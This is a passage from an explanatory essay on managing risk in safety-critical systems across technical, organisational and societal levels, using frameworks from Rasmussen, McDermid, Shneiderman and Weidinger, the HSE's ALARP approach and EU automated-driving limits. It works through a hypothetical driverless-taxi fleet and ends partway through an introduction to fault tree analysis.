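# Managing risk in safety-critical systems at the technical, organisational and societal levels

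## What the three levels are and where they come from

A safety-critical system is one that can kill or injure people if it fails or behaves wrongly, such as an aircraft, a railway signal, a chemical plant, an infusion pump or a car's brakes. Engineers do much of the work of keeping such systems safe, but a company decides how much time and money they get, and a government decides whether the company may sell the result. Writers on safety therefore often divide the work into levels. The technical level covers the system's design, analysis and testing, and the tasks of its operators. The organisational level covers the management, procedures, incentives and culture of the companies that build and run the system. The societal level covers laws, regulators, public expectations and the system's effects on the population as a whole.

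### The basic terms

A gas boiler in a flat illustrates the basic terms. If leaves block the flue, carbon monoxide builds up in the kitchen. This is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. Here the harm is poisoning, which can happen if somebody is at home with the windows shut. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Judged by likelihood alone, a boiler that gives someone a headache every winter would seem a greater risk than one with a small chance of killing a family.

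A yearly service, a sensor that cuts off the gas and an alarm all lower the risk. Some risk remains, because the alarm's battery can run flat in the same week that the flue blocks. The risk that remains after all safety measures are in place is called the residual risk.

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a University of York study for the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, uses much the same terms. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so nobody can call a system safe until somebody has decided what risk is acceptable. It limits harm to physical injury and damage to health, which excludes purely financial loss but includes indirect harm, such as illness caused by a power plant's emissions. Engineers usually grade severity in words, from a single minor injury up to multiple deaths, and more often express likelihood as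 a number, such as a probability of failure per hour of operation.

### Rasmussen's six levels

The best-known diagram of the levels, in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), has six. Rasmussen drew it after several decades of research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group started at the bottom level, with control systems for hazardous industrial plants. When they compared their designs with accident records, they found they also had to study the operators, then the people who prepare the operators' work, then managers, and finally the lawmakers who try to influence managers' priorities.

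| Level | What passes down from it | What passes up from it | Who studies it | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | (Receives public opinion) | Political science, law, economics, sociology | Changing political climate and public awareness |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Safety reviews, accident analyses | Economics, decision theory, organisational sociology | Changing political climate and public awareness |
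| Company | Company policy | Incident reports | Industrial engineering, management and organisation | Changing market conditions and financial pressure |
| Management | Plans | Operations reviews | Industrial engineering, management and organisation | Changing market conditions and financial pressure |
| Staff | Action | Logs and work reports | Psychology, human factors, human-machine interaction | Changing competence and levels of education |
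| Work (the hazardous process) | | Observations, data | Mechanical, chemical and electrical engineering | Fast pace of technological change |

Rasmussen names five groups of disciplines and four pressures for the six levels, so some of them span two rows.

As laws, rules and plans pass down the levels, people at each level use their own judgement to interpret them and add local detail that those above did not have. Legislators weigh safety against employment and the trade balance, and write limits in general terms. Regulators, industry associations and unions turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace. A company has to fit those rules to its own equipment, its managers turn policy into plans, and its staff act on the plans. Information passes back up as operators log their observations, managers review operations, the company reports incidents to its regulator, and government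 hears of safety reviews, accident analyses and public opinion.

Each discipline models its own level. Rasmussen accepts that these models help in designing tools for individual decision-makers, but he denies that they can be added up into a model of the whole, partly because people adapt. His group often found that people responded to a local safety improvement in unpredicted ways that cancelled the gain. He cites radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. Anti-lock brakes shorten the stopping distance in an engineer's model, but a driver who trusts them may drive faster and lose the benefit.

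Whether one person's decision is safe also depends on decisions other people make elsewhere. Rasmussen illustrates this with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. In his causal tree, a shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely brought excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard, all of which reduced stability. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to change their docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each of these people was trying to save money or time in an ordinary job, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up. Even a good model of one department leaves out the decisions elsewhere that made its normal choices dangerous.

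The levels also change at different speeds, with technology the fastest, then management practice, then law. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate prescriptive rules. Research on the upper levels tends to cover many industries at once, which makes the gap harder to see. For example, a sociologist who gives the same questionnaire to managers in hospitals, factories and banks learns little about the particular process that might cause a fatal accident.

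He therefore wants researchers to study one kind of hazard at a time, from the legislature down to the machinery, and to draw its control structure, a diagram showing who constrains whom and which reports they use to learn the results. How people can learn depends on the kind of hazard. For frequent small accidents, such as injuries on building sites, they can count injuries and watch the average. For hotel fires or train collisions, they mostly improve designs after the latest disaster. For a nuclear meltdown, they have to rely on prediction because they cannot wait for data.

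Rasmussen's evidence consists largely of accident histories, and an investigator could draw the Zeebrugge tree only after the ship had capsized. The histories make a strong case that single-level models miss important things, including the slow drift of whole organisations towards the limit of safe operation. They are weaker evidence that a model of all six levels would have given a warning in time.

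### From six levels to three

McDermid and colleagues use three layers. The governance layer comprises laws, standards and softer incentives that push organisations towards good practice. Governments use it to express how much residual risk society will accept. The management layer coordinates design, operation and maintenance, often across several firms in a supply chain. The task and technical layer covers the technology, its safety analysis, and the tasks of users and operators. It also includes people who never agreed to take part, such as the pedestrian killed in Tempe, Arizona, by an Uber test vehicle that failed to recognise her as she pushed a bicycle.

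The York group keep the layers in one framework because interactions between them can produce failures that nobody could have predicted, or can control, from a single layer. Rasmussen's reason was similar. The study discusses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at two layers. At the technical layer, pilots found it extremely difficult to override MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. At the governance layer, the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft keep flying after the first accident. The York group call the framework a first iteration and do not present it as a validated method.

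Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, rename the layers slightly (technical and human factors, management and operations, regulation and governance) and apply them to automated driving. They argue that technical measures alone cannot reduce the residual risk of such complex systems to a tolerable level, because engineers cannot fully specify what the system must handle. A human driver understands a great deal about a street that nobody has written down. When software takes over the driving, engineers have to write it down, and because streets are unpredictable they will miss some situations. Testing exposes some of the omissions, and the rest come to light in service. An operator therefore has to watch the vehicles, and a regulator needs the authority to restrict them. Burton and McDermid confine their proposals to machine learning that does specific tasks in a well-defined context,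 and say that artificial general intelligence needs much more research.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, came to three levels from a different problem. Hundreds of documents on AI ethics existed, and software teams with deadlines could not tell what to do about them. Shneiderman (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice*, answered with 15 recommendations, which he also set out on a single page, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020):

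- For a team: audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing to enhance fairness; explainable user interfaces.
- For an organisation: leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training oriented to safety; extensive reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standard practices.
- For an industry: government intervention and regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance companies that compensate for AI failures; non-governmental and civil society organisations; professional organisations and research institutes.

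Most of these have a model in an older field. The audit trail is a "flight data recorder for every robot", near-miss reporting follows NASA's system for aviation, and the review boards resemble monthly meetings in hospitals. Insurers would insist on standards for AI, as they have long insisted on building codes.

In his summary in Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman notes that critics regard the team practices as luxuries that are impractical for most teams while innovation moves so fast. Sceptics also expect a company's commitment to safety to be modest and short-lived under short-term budgets and competition. He replies that companies can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, which in effect uses the industry level to make up for a weakness at the organisational one. But company experts often dominate professional bodies and may press for looser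 standards, which weakens the industry level too. Shneiderman offers the list as a start for discussion that could lead to validated practices. The list is supported by the record of aviation, medicine and construction, and how well that record applies to AI is an open question.

### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also use three layers, but to classify safety evaluations by what the evaluator examines. The paper covers AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Capability evaluation looks at the AI system and its components, such as its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluation looks at the people who use the system or encounter its output. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the society, economy and natural environment around the system.

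False information shows why they want all three layers. An evaluator at the capability layer can measure how often a model produces factual errors. Whether anyone believes the errors depends on who is reading and whether the application labels the text as machine-made, so the evaluator also has to study readers. Experiments with individual readers can't show whether public trust in the media will suffer, because that also depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions.

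They then collected the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. The collection included only evaluations that the group and its reviewers knew of. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues followed it with a systematic search of English-language work up to December 2023. They labelled more than 200 evaluations and again found few outside the capability layer. They thought this was partly because AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks, and partly because outsiders can query a commercial model but seldom see its training data or filters.

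A list of test questions and a study of the labour market each count as one evaluation in these totals, so the totals measure neither effort nor how well anyone has covered a risk. Both collections stop in 2023. More recent work suggests that the gap at the middle layer has not closed. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), people who take part in safety evaluations still typically act as outside assessors. In one of its examples, Google asked experts to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The experts' verdicts show how accurate the answers were, but not what a person with bad intentions could have done with them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) reaches a compatible view from the history of transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical safety, where useful metrics had to apply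 to real-world performance.

### Where the schemes do not match

| Level | Rasmussen | McDermid and colleagues | Shneiderman | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Work, staff | Task and technical | Team | Capability, and part of human interaction |
| Organisational | Company, management | Management | Organisation | No counterpart |
| Societal | Government, regulators and associations | Governance | Industry | Systemic impact (effects only) |

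The first three schemes agree fairly well but differ on some details. Rasmussen gives the staff who run a process their own level, whereas the York group put them in with the technology. The team in Shneiderman's scheme is a group of developers, who have no obvious place among Rasmussen's six levels because those describe running a plant more than designing it. Developers belong in the technical row because of what they produce. In 2020, Shneiderman also counted government as part of industry oversight, alongside auditors and insurers. In a later chapter, *Introduction* (2022), government is a fourth level.

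The last column fits badly because it has no place for a company's management and its bottom row contains no regulators. Rasmussen's diagram has the opposite gap, because it shows society as a source of laws and opinions but not as something the hazardous process might damage.

This is because "level" has two meanings. In the first three schemes, it refers to who manages the risk. For Weidinger and colleagues, it refers to where an evaluator should look for harm. They treat who should act as a separate matter, giving the main responsibility for capability tests to model developers, for human interaction to application makers, and for systemic impact to governments and other third parties. They expect these responsibilities to overlap.

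The confusion does the most harm with the phrase "societal level", which people use to mean both regulators and effects on society. If they think only of regulators, they may assume that a licence covers a product's wider effects, when the licensing authority may have examined only crashes. People who think only of effects on society may measure those effects carefully without making anyone responsible for reducing them.

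### A taxi fleet, and the order of work

An invented example helps to distinguish the two meanings. A company runs a fleet of driverless taxis in one city, and each taxi is in use for 10 hours a day.

Suppose the taxis sometimes fail to detect cyclists at dusk. The harm falls on one cyclist at a time, yet people at any of the three levels could deal with it. Engineers could fit a better sensor, the company could stop its service at sunset, or the regulator could make daylight a condition of the licence. Now suppose the taxis detect everyone, but so many of them circle the centre waiting for passengers that ambulances arrive late. No single taxi is at fault, and the harm falls on the city's population. McDermid and colleagues similarly describe pollution from cars as a result of whole populations of cars over time. Here too, the city might cap the fleet, the company might change its pricing,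 or engineers might change the routing software.

Managing these risks has a natural order. Someone first has to set a limit on how often a taxi may kill a person, because until then the engineers cannot say whether a sensor is good enough. The engineers then look for hazards, turn them into design requirements, and gather evidence that the design meets the limit. That evidence is only as trustworthy as the company that produces it, so the company's organisation needs attention next, followed by the effects on the city that no test of a single taxi would reveal. The people who write the software have to know the legal duties, and the people who grant the licence have to see the test results. Once the taxis carry passengers, the company monitors them, investigates accidents and corrects the design. What it learns can lead to changes in any earlier decision, including the limit.

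The developer of a general-purpose AI model has difficulty at the first step because it must set a limit without a full list of the model's uses. The model can do many kinds of task, and other firms build it into many products. The taxi company can at least say what its vehicles are for and which streets they will use.

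## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An acceptance criterion is the stated limit that residual risk must not exceed. Without one, the taxi company's engineers could keep fitting cameras and lowering the top speed indefinitely, because any taxi in service carries some risk of killing someone.

Engineers can estimate how many people a taxi fleet will kill and how much it would cost to reduce that number. They have no special authority to judge whether cheap rides are worth those deaths, particularly as some of the dead will be cyclists and pedestrians who never took a taxi. Burton and McDermid assign that judgement to governments and public authorities.

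### Who sets the limit

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares four older industries (nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation) and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and leave producers to prove that they meet it. The level varies between agencies. The US nuclear regulator wants the chance of reactor failure kept below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000. British regulators rely less on numbers and judge each plant separately. Governments also tend to act late. The United States first introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976.

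Manufacturers of driverless vehicles have a much larger say in how much risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. It can consult ISO 21448, an international standard on vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard lists four principles for justifying a criterion, and that each needs a benchmark. Three of them appear below. The fourth, minimal endogenous mortality, compares the new risk with the death rate people already face. But Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on choosing the number itself.

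A company that sells a product without setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk is still choosing to accept whatever risk the product carries. AI developers have had even more freedom. Behrens and Özcan found that these developers largely governed themselves. Several have written their own capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which they promise extra safeguards.

Producers know their systems best, which is a reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. But the taxi company collects the fares while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit. The authority that approves the vehicle can object, though without a limit of its own it has to start the argument from the manufacturer's.

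### Fixed limits and ALARP

Britain has tried harder than most countries to decide publicly how much risk is acceptable. The inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, and HSE did so in 1988. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, is the fullest statement of the approach, now extended to all the industries HSE regulates.

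HSE sorts the rules that regulators use into three kinds and finds a flaw in each:

- An equity rule gives everyone the same right to protection and forbids any risk above a fixed ceiling. Regulators who apply it tend to assume the worst case, which can alarm people needlessly and cost far more than it is worth.
- A utility rule compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. It has no ceiling, so a large enough benefit could justify a very high risk to a few people.
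- A technology rule demands the best available controls everywhere. Applied strictly, it would oblige a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as a plant that makes medicines.

HSE combines them by dividing risk into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the bottom region, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually ask for further reductions. In the tolerable region between them, a company may run a risk only if it has made that risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

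For fatal accidents, HSE defines the boundaries by individual risk, the yearly chance that a given exposed person is killed. The table lists these boundaries alongside some actual death rates from the same document.

| Yearly chance of death | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | **Ceiling for workers** |
| 1 in 10,000 | **Ceiling for members of the public** |
| 1 in 12,984 | Workers in farming, forestry and inland fishing, 1999/2000 |
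| 1 in 16,800 | Road accidents, whole UK population, 1999 |
| 1 in 21,438 | Construction workers, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | **Top of the broadly acceptable region, for everyone** |
| 1 in 1,510,000 | Gas incidents, whole population of Great Britain, 1994–1999 |

The lower boundary is low because HSE set it against the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra risk of one in a million increases that by a ten-thousandth. The upper limits are generous. Even farm workers faced only a thirteenth of the risk their limit allowed. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In practice, therefore, ALARP mostly determines how far risks must be reduced.

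The test for ALARP comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court put the risk on one side of a scale and, on the other, the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent D deaths on average, and the regulator values the prevention of one death at V. The employer must adopt it unless

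C > k × D × V

where k is a disproportion factor greater than 1. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the same sum with k equal to 1. HSE gives no fixed value for k, and says that the size of the bias towards safety has to be argued from the circumstances. For V it used about £1 million in 2001 prices, a figure borrowed from road-safety appraisal, and twice that for deaths from cancer. It ignores whether the company can afford the measure, so a struggling firm has the same duty as a rich one.

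Few companies need to do this calculation. HSE starts from established good practice, assuming that the people who agreed it struck the right balance, and expects explicit calculation mainly where no good practice exists. This keeps ALARP workable for scaffolding or gas boilers. There is little established practice for driverless taxis, so their makers have to argue about k and D directly, and only a court can finally decide whether their argument is sound. In return, society gets a continuing duty, so a company must reassess what is reasonably practicable when a cheaper sensor comes on the market.

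HSE still relies on the framework and says its principles have not changed, although in 2025 it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it gives its inspectors. HSE also says the framework is not guidance for companies, but *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes it as widely used in industry. HSE had already cautioned in its guidance on nuclear power that exactly the same limits do not apply to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

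### No worse than what exists

A regulator can avoid choosing a ceiling by asking that a new system be no more dangerous than the one it replaces. The usual name for this is GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". If R is risk, the rule is

R(new) ≤ R(old)

A similar criterion, positive risk balance, requires an actual reduction in risk. To estimate R(new) for an automated car, engineers can list the traffic scenarios it will meet. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes multiplying how often the car meets each scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then adding up the results.

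Politicians and the public can follow a comparison of this kind more easily than a very small probability. But it requires a baseline, and Burton and McDermid recommend it only where the baseline data exist. GAMAB also carries over the risks that society tolerated before, so if people have grown used to a high death rate on the roads, the new system is allowed to match it. And because the rule applies to total harm, a fleet could pass while killing a few more cyclists if it saved many passengers, and the total would not show that the harm was unequally distributed.

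The comparison should also stay within the taxi's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A taxi that works only in daylight on dry streets would look very safe compared with all human driving, which includes driving on icy roads at night. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU regulation states this restriction explicitly, but that UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which also uses human driving as its baseline, omits it.

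A comparison with human drivers must also specify which drivers. Accident records include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and being safer than them is a weak standard. The Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, which suggests a comparison with the average driver. But it also tells manufacturers to take account of the state of the art in technology and, where available, data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles.

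A competent driver is a stricter standard than an average driver, but is harder to measure against because accident statistics show what drivers did, not what a careful driver would have done in their place. The standard may also be too lenient for tasks that machines do better than people. In its test scenarios, the Commission allows approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to react, but assumes that an automated vehicle starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, most automated vehicles must avoid a car that cuts in more than 1.41 seconds before impact. At that limit, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would hit the car before braking.

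### What the EU figure means for a fleet

In a footnote to the regulation, the Commission suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in every 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that no unreasonable risk results. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but left the footnote unchanged. A UN forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

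Suppose the taxi company exactly meets the EU figure. With 1,000 taxis, each in use for 10 hours a day, the sum is:

1,000 × 10 × 365 = 3.65 million hours a year

3.65 million × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.37 deaths a year

That is about one death every two years and nine months. If the company expands to 100,000 taxis, the hours rise to 365 million and the expected deaths to about 37 a year, or one every ten days.

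Each taxi is as safe as before. Yet a city that would accept a death every few years from a new service might shut down one that killed somebody every ten days. HSE observes that, for hazards in general, the risk to any one person may be low and the total still unacceptable to the public. Burton and McDermid expect targets to need adjusting as use grows. To hold the total at 0.37 deaths a year while the fleet grows a hundredfold, the company would have to reduce the rate to 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

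Society may be wrong to ask for this, because a fleet of 100,000 taxis replaces a lot of human driving, which would also have killed people. If those drivers had caused deaths at the same hourly rate, the taxis would have added nothing to the city's total. The strict limit could even lead to more deaths if it kept a safer service off the streets. The case for the limit therefore depends largely on whether the taxis replace car journeys or bus and train journeys. In the EU, the larger fleet is still some way off. For most uses, manufacturers still rely on a small-series scheme that caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year, so 100,000 taxis of one type would take 67 years to register. The Commission has begun to lift the cap only for automated parking.

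The same numbers also give individual risk. If the city has a million inhabitants who share the danger equally, the small fleet exposes each of them to a yearly risk of 0.37 in a million, which is inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. The large fleet exposes each of them to a yearly risk of about 1 in 27,000, which is in the tolerable region and not far below the British road risk in the table. In reality, a courier who cycles among the taxis all day is much more exposed than someone who works at home.

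In the tolerable region, ALARP can require safety measures that the EU figure does not. A sensor that halved the large fleet's deaths and lasted five years would prevent about 91 deaths, a benefit worth £91 million at HSE's 2001 value, or £910 per taxi. At £2,000 per taxi, the sensor would cost a little over twice its benefit and fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company would have to argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it might well lose. At £50,000 per taxi, it would surely win. A company held only to 10⁻⁷ could ignore the sensor at either price, because its fleet already complies.

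### Many small accidents or one large one

The calculations so far use average deaths, which don't show how many people die in each accident. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once, and analysts plot it on a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 50 people also kills at least 10. Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 upwards gives the average number of deaths per year.

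Two hypothetical taxi fleets each kill an average of 0.5 people a year. In the first, a crash kills one person about every two years. The second normally kills nobody, but each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the company releases faulty software that kills 500 people.

| | Scattered-crash fleet | Faulty-update fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents a year killing 1 or more | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Accidents a year killing 50 or more | 0 | 0.001 |
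| Average deaths a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both fleets run the same number of hours, they score the same on a criterion measured in deaths per hour, such as the EU figure. Over 20 years, the faulty-update fleet also has a 98 per cent chance of causing no deaths, so most observers would wrongly conclude from experience that it was safer.

HSE has a limit that does separate the two fleets. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The faulty-update fleet, at 1 in 1,000, is at five times the limit. The limit doesn't apply to the scattered-crash fleet, because none of its accidents kills 50 or more people.

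The limit derives from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population to be just tolerable. HSE therefore confines the criterion to major industrial installations, and says that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It fits taxis poorly because a chemical works has one location and a known set of neighbours, whereas a software update reaches every taxi in every city the company serves. HSE also wrote the limit for deaths in a single event, but the 500 deaths might come in 400 separate crashes during one morning. It would be perverse to excuse the company on that ground if one mistake had caused all the crashes, but the criterion does not specify whether they would count as a single event.

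One simple way to extend the limit to other numbers of deaths is to require that accidents ten times as deadly be ten times as rare. The limit for 500 deaths is then 1 in 50,000 a year, which the faulty-update fleet exceeds 50 times over. For single deaths, the limit is one fatal accident in 100 years, which the scattered-crash fleet also exceeds 50 times over. The line this rule produces treats the two fleets alike because it keeps frequency multiplied by deaths constant. A dislike of disasters in particular would require a steeper line.

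Analysts can account for that dislike by raising the number of deaths to a power before multiplying by the frequency. In SATW's *Background information*, a collection of workshop papers from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, the risk researcher Wolfgang Kröger gives a usual range for the exponent of 1.2 to 2. The scattered-crash fleet scores 0.5 whatever the exponent, because one raised to any power is one. The faulty-update fleet scores 1.7 with an exponent of 1.2 and 250 with an exponent of 2. That makes it three and a half times as bad or 500 times as bad, depending on the exponent, and no measurement can determine which exponent is right. Kröger recommends frequency-consequence diagrams, which show the two quantities separately.

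Someone who thinks every death counts the same should be indifferent between the fleets. The faulty update could still be worse, because 500 casualties in one morning would overwhelm the hospitals and the shock might end a service that was saving lives elsewhere. But those are additional harms, and an analyst could try to estimate them directly instead of hiding them in an exponent.

### Objections to numerical limits

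A figure like 10⁻⁷ looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of the system. Nuclear engineers have more practice with such figures than most, and Kröger compares their calculations with the record. They typically calculate 1 to 10 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, and about 2 per million for some new or well-upgraded plants. The world had seen three to five such accidents, depending on how one counts Fukushima, in 12,500 to 15,500 reactor-years, or one for every 2,500 to 5,200 reactor-years. The difference suggests that analysts had left out some of the ways plants fail, although the record mixes old reactors with new ones and does not refute the calculation for any single plant.

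Estimates can also overstate risk. Open University teaching material describes a one-in-a-million figure as an upper bound, with the true risk probably lower and perhaps zero. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it is an upper bound.

HSE replies that its limits are guidelines to interpret with common sense, and that it expects good practice as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. Burton and McDermid go further, arguing that accident rates are losing their value as a measure for complex systems. It is hard to show with confidence that a vehicle meets a target accident rate. Streets vary so much that results from one set of tests may not hold elsewhere, and both the software and its surroundings keep changing, so old data become a poor guide. They would add criteria for particular scenarios and other indicators that engineers can predict during design and then observe on the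 road. A rough limit is still useful, because it rules out a design that is a thousand times too dangerous even if the risk estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten.

Consent is harder to deal with, because a taxi endangers pedestrians who, unlike its passengers, never chose to take the risk. HSE makes some allowance for this by setting the limit on risk to the public ten times lower than the limit for workers. The Commission forbids manufacturers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of the people in it. These rules protect pedestrians without obtaining their consent. The closest substitute for consent is a public decision like the one about Canvey Island, but such a decision also binds people who disagree with it.

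Regulators sometimes impose controls even when the average risk is low. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and British regulators normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. Public consultation still confirmed a wish for licences, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE concluded that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures. The average risk from gas is also low, at below one in a million, but some landlords skip the cheap safety checks and leave their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action against this practice where appropriate. Both decisions are compatible with numerical limits, provided that the limits set a minimum level of public protection and do not rule out other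 considerations.

The £1 million figure means that an average individual would pay about £10 to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each pay £10, they raise £1 million and can expect one fewer death among them, without knowing whose. The figure attracts the most hostility because it sounds like the price of a person, but HSE distinguishes it from the value that society or a court might put on the life of a real person.

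This answers the objection that the figure puts a price on individuals, but the figure still depends on what people say or show they would pay, which varies with the kind of death. HSE's doubling of the figure for cancer was a provisional judgement that it planned to test. A decision about safety spending implies a value even when nobody states one. If the taxi company turns down the £2,000 sensor, it declines to spend £200 million to prevent 91 deaths, and so implicitly decides that £2.2 million is too much to pay to prevent one death.

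## Finding the hazards and setting design requirements

A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour applies to a whole taxi in traffic. The engineer who chooses a camera or designs the brakes needs a limit for that part and a description of what it must handle. Engineers work these out in five steps: they define the conditions in which the taxi will work, list the hazards, analyse their causes, grade the hazards, and write requirements. They usually repeat the steps, because a cause found late can reveal an unlisted hazard.

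### Conditions and hazards

Suppose the company defines the operational design domain as city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Night driving adds pedestrians in dark clothes, and the speed limit affects how far away the taxi must detect them. Excluding snow also creates work for the engineers, because snow may start during a journey, and the taxi then has to detect it and find somewhere to stop. Burton and McDermid count an incomplete description of the domain among the sources of uncertainty about safety. Engineers use the description to judge whether their training and test data cover enough, so anything missing from it is likely to be missing from the data too.

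*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical rules for listing hazards. Engineers first list losses, such as a death or a damaged vehicle, and then the hazards that could lead to them. "A pedestrian steps into the road" is not a hazard, because the company does not control pedestrians. "The camera fails" is a cause of a hazard, and an engineer who starts there may never think of the other causes. "The taxi is moving" is not a hazard either, because a taxi has to move to be useful. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards, which engineers can subdivide later.

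One hazard on the taxi company's list would be "the taxi does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". More than 100 techniques exist for analysing such a hazard, but analysts regularly use only a few, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015).

### From a broken part to the accident

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. An analyst lists every part, writes down each way it can fail, and follows the effect up to the whole system. The analyst then scores how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system with five-point scales, so their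 numbers could run from 1 to 125. A few rows for the taxi might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | Taxi relies on radar alone | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Radar | No signal | Taxi relies on the camera alone | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving computer | Brake command arrives late | Taxi stops too late | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
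| Brakes | Less pressure than commanded | Taxi stops too late | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

An analyst who goes down the parts list in order is unlikely to forget the radar. The scores are less reliable. The dirty lens and the weak brakes both score 30, although the lens has a backup and weak brakes alone could kill somebody. Sulaman and colleagues also describe their detection scale as giving 5 to causes that existing checks will very probably catch. Multiplying by that score makes an easily caught fault look more urgent, which is the reverse of usual practice.

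FMEA also considers one failure at a time. In the table, the failure of either sensor looks tolerable because the other can still detect the person, but no row covers both sensors missing the same person.

### From the accident back to its causes

Fault tree analysis deals with combinations. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s, under a US Air Force contract, to analyse the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and asks what could cause it. AND joins causes that must all be present, and OR joins causes that are each enough alone. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until only basic events remain. For the taxi:

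No braking = (camera misses AND radar misses) OR computer sends no brake command OR brakes do not respond

Analysts call the smallest sets of basic events that can produce the top event minimal cut sets. The taxi has three: the two sensors together, the computer alone, and the brakes alone. If the basic events are rare and independent, the probabilities follow directly:

P(no braking) ≈ P(camera misses) × P(radar misses) + P(no command) + P(no response)

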